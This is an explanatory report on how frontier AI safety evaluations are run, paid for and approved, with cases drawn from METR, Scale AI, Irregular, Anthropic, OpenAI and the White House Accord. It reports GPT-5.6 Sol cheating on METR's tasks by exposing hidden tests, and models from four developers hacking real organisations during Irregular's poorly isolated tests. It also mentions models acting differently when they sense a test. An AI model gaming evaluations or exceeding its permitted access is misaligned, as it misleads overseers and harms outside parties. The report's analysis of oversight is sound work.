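# Who should run and approve safety evaluations of frontier AI, and would rival powers accept one company's results?

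## What an approved evaluation is and which roles must be filled

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves and report some of the results when they release a model. Outside evaluators also test some models, and demand for them is growing. Executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on September 29, 2026, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" among the accord's pledges.

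An approved evaluation is one whose result a government, law or agreement treats as sufficient for some purpose, such as releasing a model. Someone has to run it, and others have to believe the result, including competing companies and states that distrust each other.

### One evaluation, three answers

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how much AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR records how reliably the model finishes each task and calculates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

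Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it slipped code into an intermediate submission to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The time horizon is more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success, and 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these measurements robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

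So the same runs give results that differ by more than a factor of twenty, depending on the scoring rule. Whoever writes that rule has a good deal of power over the result, which is one reason it matters whether the developer writes it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a developer's own results fall short. A developer cannot foresee every outside risk of its system, and the people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that gains from releasing it. Outsiders reading the published results can rarely tell under what conditions the company ran the test, or whether it softened or withheld bad findings. Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, said in a talk that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (described in Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*).

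The complaint varies a little depending on who makes it. A competitor that spends heavily on safety loses out if a careless firm can make the same claims for less money. A government that wants to use the model has to decide without seeing the confidential details. The public bears much of the risk and has the least information. None of this makes a developer's results false, and Brundage and colleagues concede that outsiders often have the credibility a company lacks but not its access. Developers also see some use in outside checks. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that "in appropriate contexts" such assessments may help to confirm safety claims, add an independent method and supply missing expertise.

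### Seven jobs under one word

The question of which body should "hold" the evaluations combines at least seven jobs, which product safety regulation separated long ago. American law requires makers and importers of children's products to have them tested by an outside laboratory. The regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), sets out the system in its *Third Party Testing Guidance* and *Lab Accreditation*. Here is who does each job in that system and in METR's test of Sol.

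| Job | Children's product in the United States | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | Lawmakers and CPSC | METR for tasks and scoring, OpenAI for the danger threshold |
| Keep the test material | Little to keep secret | METR |
| Run the test | A laboratory that CPSC accepts | METR |
| Choose and pay the evaluator | The maker or importer | OpenAI grants access; METR takes no fee |
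| Approve evaluators | An accreditation body, then CPSC | Nobody |
| Publish the result | The maker or importer, in a certificate | METR, after OpenAI's review |
| Act on the result | The maker or importer, CPSC, customs | OpenAI |

A toy maker picks and pays the laboratory that tests its toys. CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* advises small firms to get two or three estimates first. This may encourage makers to look for a lenient tester, but they don't write the safety rule or decide which of the more than 600 accepted laboratories stay on the list.

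A manufacturer may even own the laboratory. CPSC accepts such a "firewalled" laboratory if it finds that consumers would be at least as safe as with an independent one. The laboratory must also have procedures for reporting any attempt at undue influence to CPSC immediately and for letting staff report such attempts confidentially. Two of the four laboratories that CPSC accepted on these terms in 2010 belonged to Mattel, one in Thailand and one in China. Laboratories owned by governments, including foreign ones, can qualify under different conditions. One is that manufacturers in that country should, as far as practicable, be free to use a laboratory that their government does not control. CPSC therefore requires safeguards suited to each kind of ownership instead of excluding all laboratories owned by manufacturers or governments.

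Keeping the test material matters for AI evaluations, though it barely matters for toy testing. A toy maker who reads the test method and then removes the lead from the paint has done what the rule is for. Training a model on the test questions raises its score but may change nothing else. For this reason, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, withholds one set of tasks from all outside parties, compares results on it with results on the rest, and gives developers only summary statistics.

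### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

People use these four words loosely, and a company can gain if readers take "tested" to mean "certified". ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this kind of work, defines them more narrowly.

Testing uses a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of an object, such as the lead content of paint or the share of coding tasks a model completes. It doesn't require a pass mark. In an audit, the auditor gathers information about an object and judges how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The object can be a product or a company's management system. Certification is a third party's statement that the object meets the requirements. Accreditation is a statement that the tester is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of work.

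Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the Children's Product Certificate is a declaration, not a certification, because the maker or importer issues it. A consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, and a regulator or government buyer counts as a second party because it represents the users. In AI, "third-party" is usually used more loosely to mean an evaluator that is neither the developer nor owned by it.

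METR's work on Sol was mostly testing. An audit, which California and Illinois have taken up in law, covers more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access to confidential information and to check a developer's safety claims and its practices across the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. They also propose a programme to accredit these auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. For now, some evaluators have a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions. SecureBio helped to write the standard and describes how it complies. In ISO/IEC's terms, SecureBio's description is again a declaration, and it is open to the same objection that evaluators raise against developers.

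### Why a certificate means less for AI than for a boiler

Three things that make a boiler test reliable are less certain for a frontier model. An inspector tests a boiler by filling it with water, raising the pressure above what it will meet in service, and looking for leaks. Engineers know how the result relates to years of use, a second inspector would get much the same reading, and the steel does not behave differently because an inspector is present.

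Researchers who work on evaluations openly acknowledge the limits of their tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, called the situation "a mess". She said that nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds variation. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the evaluators' industry group, thinks that test results are still among the best evidence about safety. Mallen also thinks they have produced real findings, such as fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks are not doing so for some long-term goal.

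METR's policy director told TIME in March 2024, "The evals are not ready." At that time, models were so bad at acting on their own, even with every advantage METR could give them, that their failure was reassuring. METR's founder expected this reassurance to fade as models improved. With Sol, the problem was instead that the model was too resourceful for the test.

Results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into bringing out what a model can do, which they call "elicitation". They may rewrite prompts, give the model longer to reason, allow more attempts, or ask for a version without safeguards. NAAIMES, a network of government institutes whose ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, explains how to do this in its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The institutes warn that poor elicitation can lead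 an evaluator to significantly overestimate or underestimate a model. As a rule of thumb, they suggest trying out settings on a handful of questions, tuning them on 70 to 80 percent of the full set, and reporting results only from the rest, which the evaluator must not look at while tuning. The same underlying model may also perform differently depending on which company serves it over the internet.

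A high score shows that a model has a capability, provided it reached the score without cheating and on questions it had not seen, but a low score may show only that the evaluator did not try hard enough. This is a problem for approval, which usually depends on low scores because a safety certificate has to state that the model cannot do something, such as help build a weapon.

Trying hard takes time, and evaluators get little. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model Astra before its release, but SecureBio received four, according to a disclosure reported by NPR. AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, says outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

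Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. NAAIMES advise evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that it suspects one, but add that a lack of such signs proves nothing, and that measuring awareness the model does not express is an open research problem. Their guidance covers only automatically graded tests of models. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most issues specific to agents, the systems that carry out long tasks with tools. These omissions include much of what a government would want a certificate to cover. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

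An evaluation can become outdated when the model changes. CPSC requires a new test after any material change to a toy, which is workable because toys change infrequently. Developers adjust models, surrounding software and safeguards continually. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says, "A system that passed evaluation last month may behave differently today." Brundage and colleagues think that parts of a finding can mislead within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop holding, so approval would need continual renewal.

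### Accepting a result, and refusing it

Acceptance means acting on another party's evaluation result without repeating the test. It can depend on several organisations. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can accept a foreign laboratory's test of a toy without repeating it, but only if the laboratory is accredited by a body that belongs to an international arrangement whose members recognise each other's work.

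There are three different grounds for refusing a result, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

People who doubt an evaluator's competence believe it got the result wrong, and the usual answer is to show how the evaluation was done. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, calls for evaluators to disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

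Doubting an evaluator's honesty means believing that it, or someone with power over it, slanted the report. Both doubts can apply to the same laboratory. In January, CPSC (2026) withdrew accreditation from four laboratories in China after findings that included unreliable or falsified reports and concealment of lost accreditation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol before it was published. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Readers who trust METR will probably accept its account of the review, but those who don't have no way to check it.

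The remaining doubt concerns what the evaluator learns and passes on. Someone who tests a model without safeguards may find out how it attacks computer networks, where its defences fail and partly how the developer built it. Rival companies and foreign intelligence services would want that information. A government could therefore fully believe a foreign evaluator's report and still refuse to give that evaluator access to its own companies' models. Greater access makes an evaluator more competent but also gives it more to leak. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also need privacy from developers, because without it neither their independence nor their results deserve full trust.

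Evaluators do not always need a developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR ran without company involvement. Evaluators can do this with models that anyone can obtain, but they cannot test anything a developer keeps internal this way.

Five kinds of body could take on some or all of the seven jobs:

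- A developer can test its own models with its own staff and test material.
- A commercial firm can sell evaluation as a service, as the consultancy Accenture does in its partnership with Anthropic.
- A nonprofit such as METR or SecureBio can test models without shareholders to pay.
- A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can test on behalf of a state.
- An international body can act for several states at once, as the ten-member network does when it writes guidance for evaluators.

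## Scale AI and Irregular: one commercial evaluator serving competing developers

A commercial firm that evaluates models for several competing developers can use the same staff and tests for all of them. It also learns things about each client that the others would like to know, and one mistake in its setup can affect every client at once. Scale AI, an American company, began to lose Meta's competitors as customers after Meta bought almost half of it. Irregular, a small Israeli company, left a test environment connected to the internet, and models from four developers used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations.

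### Scale AI's agreement with the US government

Scale mainly supplies training data, the examples AI models learn from. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) selected it as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Until then the institute's voluntary testing had involved only large developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

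Scale's research lab and the US institute would develop the tests together, in areas that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them. A developer of any size could have its models tested once and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive to build and would probably still be too small to meet demand. For a small developer, a single test whose results ten institutes might read would also be much less expensive than ten separate tests.

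Scale advertised these evaluations as "AISI-approved" in its *Company Updates & Technology Articles*. The institute had approved Scale as a tester and helped write the tests, but doing well on them did not give a developer permission to do anything, so the evaluations were not approved in the full sense. Sharing results was also optional, and a developer could keep a bad one to itself.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta competes with the developers that bought Scale's data. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. OpenAI said it was also winding down its work with Scale, although it had started before the deal. Scale insisted it was still independent and would protect its customers' data.

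The contracts were for training data, so this is only indirect evidence of what developers would tolerate in an evaluator. But the same worry applies to evaluators, because an order for training data reveals what a developer wants its next model to be good at, while an evaluator may see the unreleased model itself, sometimes with its safeguards off. Meta's shares carried no votes, and Google was reportedly planning to leave before Meta could have done much with its position. A toy maker's own laboratory can stay on the CPSC's list by showing the regulator how it prevents its owner from influencing its work, but Scale had no regulator to vouch for it to Google.

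According to Scale, its agreement with the institute continued after the sale. In May 2026, Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) still presented the partnership as a working example, in which Scale builds and runs the tests while the government supplies expertise and interprets the results. Scale named no model it had tested under the agreement and no developer that had shared a result, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement ever mattered much. Scale also argued in the article that the government depends too heavily on developers to assess their own systems, but did not mention Meta's stake in the company.

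Governments may have minded Meta's stake in Scale less than Scale's customers did. Scale AI (2025) announced that Korea's AI Safety Institute had signed a memorandum of understanding with it in October 2025, four months after Meta bought the stake. The difference could be that a government institute has no unreleased model of its own to protect from Meta.

### Other testing tools that changed hands

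OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, a 23-person firm whose software lets companies test their AI applications. Developers also use it to compare large models, including Anthropic's and Google's, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). The deal had not yet closed when both companies announced it. OpenAI described its plans for "once the acquisition is finalized", and Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said closing was subject to the usual conditions.

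A company choosing between OpenAI's model and Google's could therefore compare them using OpenAI's software. This should worry competitors less than it would with a firm like Scale, because OpenAI has promised to keep supporting the open-source version. Users can read that code and run the tests on their own machines. OpenAI could still choose default tests that favor its own models, but a competitor could find out.

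Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is much larger and harder to judge. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the $12.93 billion deal and promised to keep the platform open. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, including many of the test sets that evaluators use, and publishers can restrict who downloads them. Hugging Face is therefore closer to a custodian, which keeps the test questions, answers and scoring code, than to an evaluator.

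Nvidia sells chips to most of the large developers and releases its own models, so it has a commercial interest in how models score. As the platform's owner, it might also be able to access test sets that publishers meant to keep from anyone who trains models. A promise of openness helps with public datasets, since anyone can copy one and check later whether it has changed. For restricted datasets, publishers would need a promise about who inside Nvidia can see them.

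### One test environment, four developers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in Tel Aviv in 2023. The company tests how well unreleased models can hack, and its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. It is small, with staff estimates ranging from about 35 (Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*) to about 45 (The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*). Irregular works under a developer-pays model, in which the company being tested chooses and pays its evaluator.

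In the spring of 2026 Irregular ran tests in which models had to break into fictional companies. It intended to cut the tests off from the internet, but they weren't cut off, and in a few runs a model targeted a real organisation instead.

Anthropic discovered this in July, when it checked its own records after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face in a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found the cases within two days and told Irregular on July 27. The earliest dated from April, so neither company had noticed for about three months. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that the same thing had happened with OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular also told Meta and Google, but Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal reported its case in September, according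 to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

| Developer | How it found out | When it told the public | How it explained the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review of 141,006 test runs | July 30 | A misunderstanding with Irregular, which both could have caught |
| OpenAI | From Irregular | August 4 | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
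| Meta | From Irregular | August 5 | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | From Irregular | September, after a press report | A standard evaluation in which the model stopped by itself |

#### Who was responsible

Anthropic wrote instructions telling its model that it had no internet access, but the environment Irregular supplied was connected to the internet. Anthropic thinks either company could have caught the mismatch by checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs, and it promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Meta's spokesperson instead blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN, and promised a full retrospective. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model had also changed the other company's internal systems.

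Irregular accepts that it made the error. At a conference in November, Lahav attributed it to human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The time pressure is plausible, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, describes running at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours. Developers planning a release presumably have a large influence on that schedule, and a firm that depends on their fees is badly placed to refuse it.

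Irregular also says that one scenario went wrong. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company, and the name Irregular invented for the company matched a real web domain. Its background check missed the match because the domain was obscure. Irregular's account suggests the incidents were hard to notice, since they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run, and the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Irregular says it fixed the problem before anyone disclosed it and made sure the affected parties knew. It has since expanded its manual review of what models do, and it plans to publish a white paper on running such tests safely.

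This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description. Anthropic reported three incidents in three different fictional scenarios, and the matching name played a part in only one of them. Irregular gave no total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the post. Justin Elze of TrustedSec, a security consultancy, was puzzled by Irregular's remarks on how hard it is to monitor the logs, since monitoring is essentially Irregular's job. Anthropic's version seems safer to rely on for the number of incidents, because Anthropic gave counts and said how many runs it had searched.

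#### Who told the public

Irregular knew by the end of July that all four developers' models had done this. On August 7, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that the company would not say whether the flaw had affected any client beyond the three already public. In the summary of a post later that month, Irregular said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had not commented, and would not for several more weeks. Further down in the post, Irregular mentioned only "some of the relevant parties".

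Google kept quiet on the grounds that its models had done no damage. It notified the authorities and made sure that the three companies knew, so the people most directly affected heard about it. But anyone deciding in August how far to trust Irregular's tests also had an interest, and they would have counted three affected developers when there were four.

Irregular is not solely to blame for this, since an evaluator that reveals its clients' secrets will soon lose those clients and access to their models. The problem comes from letting clients decide what becomes public. An evaluator with four clients may know about a pattern that it cannot describe until all four agree. Britain's AI Security Institute was freer to talk when it found in July that models had gone out of bounds in one of its own hacking tests. In its report, the institute named the models, gave the number and nature of the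 incidents, and committed to an independent review.

#### What the contracts might have settled

None of these accounts sets out the terms between Irregular and its clients, so outsiders can't tell who had agreed to check that the tests were isolated, how quickly one side had to warn the other, or who would pay for any harm. The organisations that the models broke into had not consented to being targets. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not reply when Martin asked whether any of these organisations was considering legal action.

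The developers have since begun to specify some of the missing terms. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and now asks every organisation that tests them with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators should by default block internet access, verify the block before every evaluation, tell the model exactly what is out of bounds, and monitor runs as they happen. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees with its testers on scope, isolation and incident reporting. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that the companies being tested are writing rules for their testers, and Irregular could have to follow four sets of rules.

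OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted to keep working with Irregular. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI gave four evaluators deeper access in November. Irregular was not among them, but that work concerns alignment and safeguards, for which Irregular is not an obvious choice. So Irregular's error, which led to real break-ins, seems to have damaged its relationships with these two developers less than a change of ownership damaged Scale's with its customers. One explanation is that better procedures can fix a faulty test environment, but they cannot help a developer whose competitor owns half of its supplier. Another is that few firms could replace Irregular.

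### How one evaluator's mistake spreads

Irregular's error concerned containment, and there is no sign that it led anyone to pass a dangerous model. A similar error in detecting a hazard would matter more for approval. Suppose five models share a hazard that any given evaluator has a 20% chance of missing. Suppose also that an evaluator uses one method on every model it tests, so it catches the hazard in all of them or in none.

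| Arrangement | Chance that all five wrongly pass | Chance that at least one wrongly passes | Expected number of wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator tests all five models | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Five independent evaluators test one model each | 0.03% | 67% | 1 |
| Two independent evaluators each test all five | 4% | 4% | 0.2 |

If five separate evaluators each check one model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the hazard, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But the chance that all five catch it is only 0.8⁵, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one dangerous model passes. Using five evaluators instead of one makes it less likely that all five models pass wrongly, but the expected number of wrong passes is still one (5 × 0.2).

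Having two independent evaluators test each model makes missed hazards rarer, provided a model fails when either evaluator finds the hazard. If each evaluator misses a hazard 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 times 0.2).

Whether one shared evaluator is worse than five separate ones depends on the kind of harm. If a single dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the shared evaluator is better, because it lets at least one through 20% of the time, compared with 67% for the separate evaluators. The separate evaluators are better if society can cope with one bad model, for example because its developer withdraws it and customers switch to another, but not with all five failing together.

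The drawbacks of overlap are twice as many tests and more false alarms. If two evaluators each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, 19% of harmless models will fail when they have to satisfy both.

Real evaluators are also never fully independent, because they read the same research and borrow each other's tests. If half of the 20% miss rate comes from a blind spot that the whole field shares, a second test lowers the rate only to about 11%, and no number of extra evaluators can bring it below 10%. Much of the benefit of a second evaluator therefore depends on it using different methods.

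Shared errors can also mislead in the other direction. For weeks, the incidents at Irregular looked like several developers independently losing control of their models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that they were mostly one problem at one supplier, and so are better evidence of how developers manage suppliers than of what models can do. That goes a little far, since Anthropic also blamed its models' willingness to carry on despite signs that the targets were real. But the four incidents involved the same misconfiguration, so it was a mistake to count them as four separate pieces of evidence about containment.

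### The case for a single provider

A single provider makes results easier to compare. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, so if five evaluators each chose their own method, a developer could look safer merely because its evaluator scored cheating differently. But a common scoring rule would solve most of this problem, and several firms could follow it, so comparability supports having one standard more than it supports having one company.

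The shortage of skilled people is a more serious problem with having several evaluators. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who leads AI at the start-up Von, counts Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations able to run this kind of testing at the highest level. Spreading their staff over more firms might make every firm worse. In the example above, if each evaluator's miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, five separate evaluators would wrongly pass 1.5 models on average instead of one. Having two of these weaker evaluators test each model would still be worthwhile, since both would miss the hazard only 9% of the time, but each developer would have to pay for and accommodate two teams.

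A shared evaluator can also pass on a warning quickly. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem two days after hearing of it from Anthropic. If each developer had used its own tester with the same flaw, three of them might have remained unaware of the problem at least until they read Anthropic's announcement and searched their own records.

Each extra evaluator also adds a place from which information about unreleased models can leak. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems. In March, someone stole an access key for public models from a researcher's server and ran up about $600,000 in usage. In May, attackers who seemed to be after money and access to frontier models probed METR's systems. At the time, a database that mistakenly included some sensitive model data had an exploitable bug. METR believes the attackers took nothing sensitive.

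Having more than one evaluator test the same model improves the testing but also raises the risk of a leak. If each evaluator has, say, a 5% chance per year of leaking what it knows about a model, adding a second raises the yearly chance of a leak to almost 10%. Using one evaluator for the whole industry would mean fewer targets, but a single break-in there could expose every developer's secrets.

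Most of these advantages also depend on the provider staying trustworthy, and on clients being able to leave if it doesn't. Google could stop using Scale because it didn't need Scale's approval to release a model. If it had, Google would have had to keep showing unreleased models to a company that Meta partly owned, or stop releasing them. A compulsory single provider would need rules on who may buy it, and probably a second approved evaluator developers could switch to if the ownership changed.

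Developers in a rival state may not accept an evaluator no matter who owns it. Scale has worked for the US Department of Defense, and in its May 2026 article it assumes that Chinese developers will not voluntarily give the United States access to their models. It proposes that the United States become able to evaluate a new Chinese model within days of its release. Such evaluations would give Washington some information about Chinese models, but they would give Beijing no reason to accept Scale's results.

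## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let such evaluators in. A few months earlier, METR, which charges developers nothing, had persuaded four competing companies to show it their internal models. Many of the issues that companies and evaluators argued about that autumn had already come up in the terms of that project.

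### What four competitors let METR see and publish

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company and how quickly their models were improving. METR wanted to judge whether AI agents at these companies could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, explains the terms of the arrangement.

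METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text. Some earlier agreements had given companies that right, and OpenAI had it again a month later for the test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

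So METR controlled its conclusions but relied on evidence the companies controlled. METR acknowledges that any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the release of its information, and that METR would have kept the departure quiet. Outsiders know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth started and left. The companies could also remove or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR promised to point this out only where it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

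METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected its choices. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons to. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

The report is much less useful for approval because it avoids comparing the four companies. A regulator or a large customer would want to know which one monitored its agents worst. The omission is understandable, since the companies might never have joined a project that published this. METR comes closest so far to being an evaluator that competing developers all accept, but they accepted it for a project that did not rank them.

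### Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is also its business partner

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise on September 12 in an essay that urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access. On September 18 Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a British AI company. The consultancy Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty in March, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026).

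Faculty's job is to attack Anthropic's models in search of flaws, assess whether they behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Outside testers already do much of this, but embedding them inside the company is new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to employees. A tester who gets a finished model for a few days can learn what it does, but not whether the developer kept its safety commitments while making it. Anthropic conceded that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

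Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as investment in AI safety. These are expected investments, not the price of evaluating Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year from each company, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

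Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work, and the two companies already had other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming a joint business group, with a dedicated practice at Accenture built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. A damaging report from Faculty would therefore hurt a product that its parent company, Accenture, recommends to clients.

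On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and its payment or other rewards should not depend on what it finds.

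Anthropic does not own Accenture, and there is no sign that the fee depends on the findings. But a joint business group looks a lot like other significant business. Accenture could reply that no single partner matters much to a company of its size, since 30,000 people are under 4% of its workforce of about 799,000. That defence seems weak because Anthropic is one of Accenture's few strategic partners. It would also need to hold for Faculty's managers, whose careers now depend on Accenture.

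Anthropic responds to worries about independence mostly by pointing to future arrangements. It says it is paying Accenture itself because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* adds that the agreement is not exclusive on either side. Anthropic plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, and Accenture can do the same work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic. But pooled funding would replace only the evaluation fee, and the joint business group would remain.

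Anthropic has also set its own conditions for evaluators. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, they need suitable expertise and independence from the developer. For example, they should not hold its shares or receive funding from it. If a fee for work counts as funding, Faculty does not obviously meet this standard either.

### The auditor clause in the White House Accord

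In the White House Accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to use outside evaluation. Nvidia and xAI had not taken part in METR's project, so the accord increased the number of companies that had at least agreed to outside evaluation in principle.

It did little to settle what the principle means. The accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. The pledge also accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, although an audit covers much more than a test. A company could probably claim to have kept the promise by hiring a firm that runs a few tests and needs permission to publish them. Because the accord is voluntary, the company would face criticism at worst.

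The letter on independence, which had over 200 signatories by mid-October, asked for more than this. It called for evaluators to be independent and to have broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies.

### The argument over who decides what to publish

Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations told Reuters that both were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5 (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published by The Indian Express).

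The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The two sides discussed having the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an employee is less likely to admit to a skipped safety test when a colleague from another department is in the room. Barring individuals from working at two companies at once might be harmless, but barring whole organisations would have prevented METR from running its project with four developers.

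Both companies disputed parts of the report. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it more or less confirmed the report's claim for new firms, saying it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports until the two sides had a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted no approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

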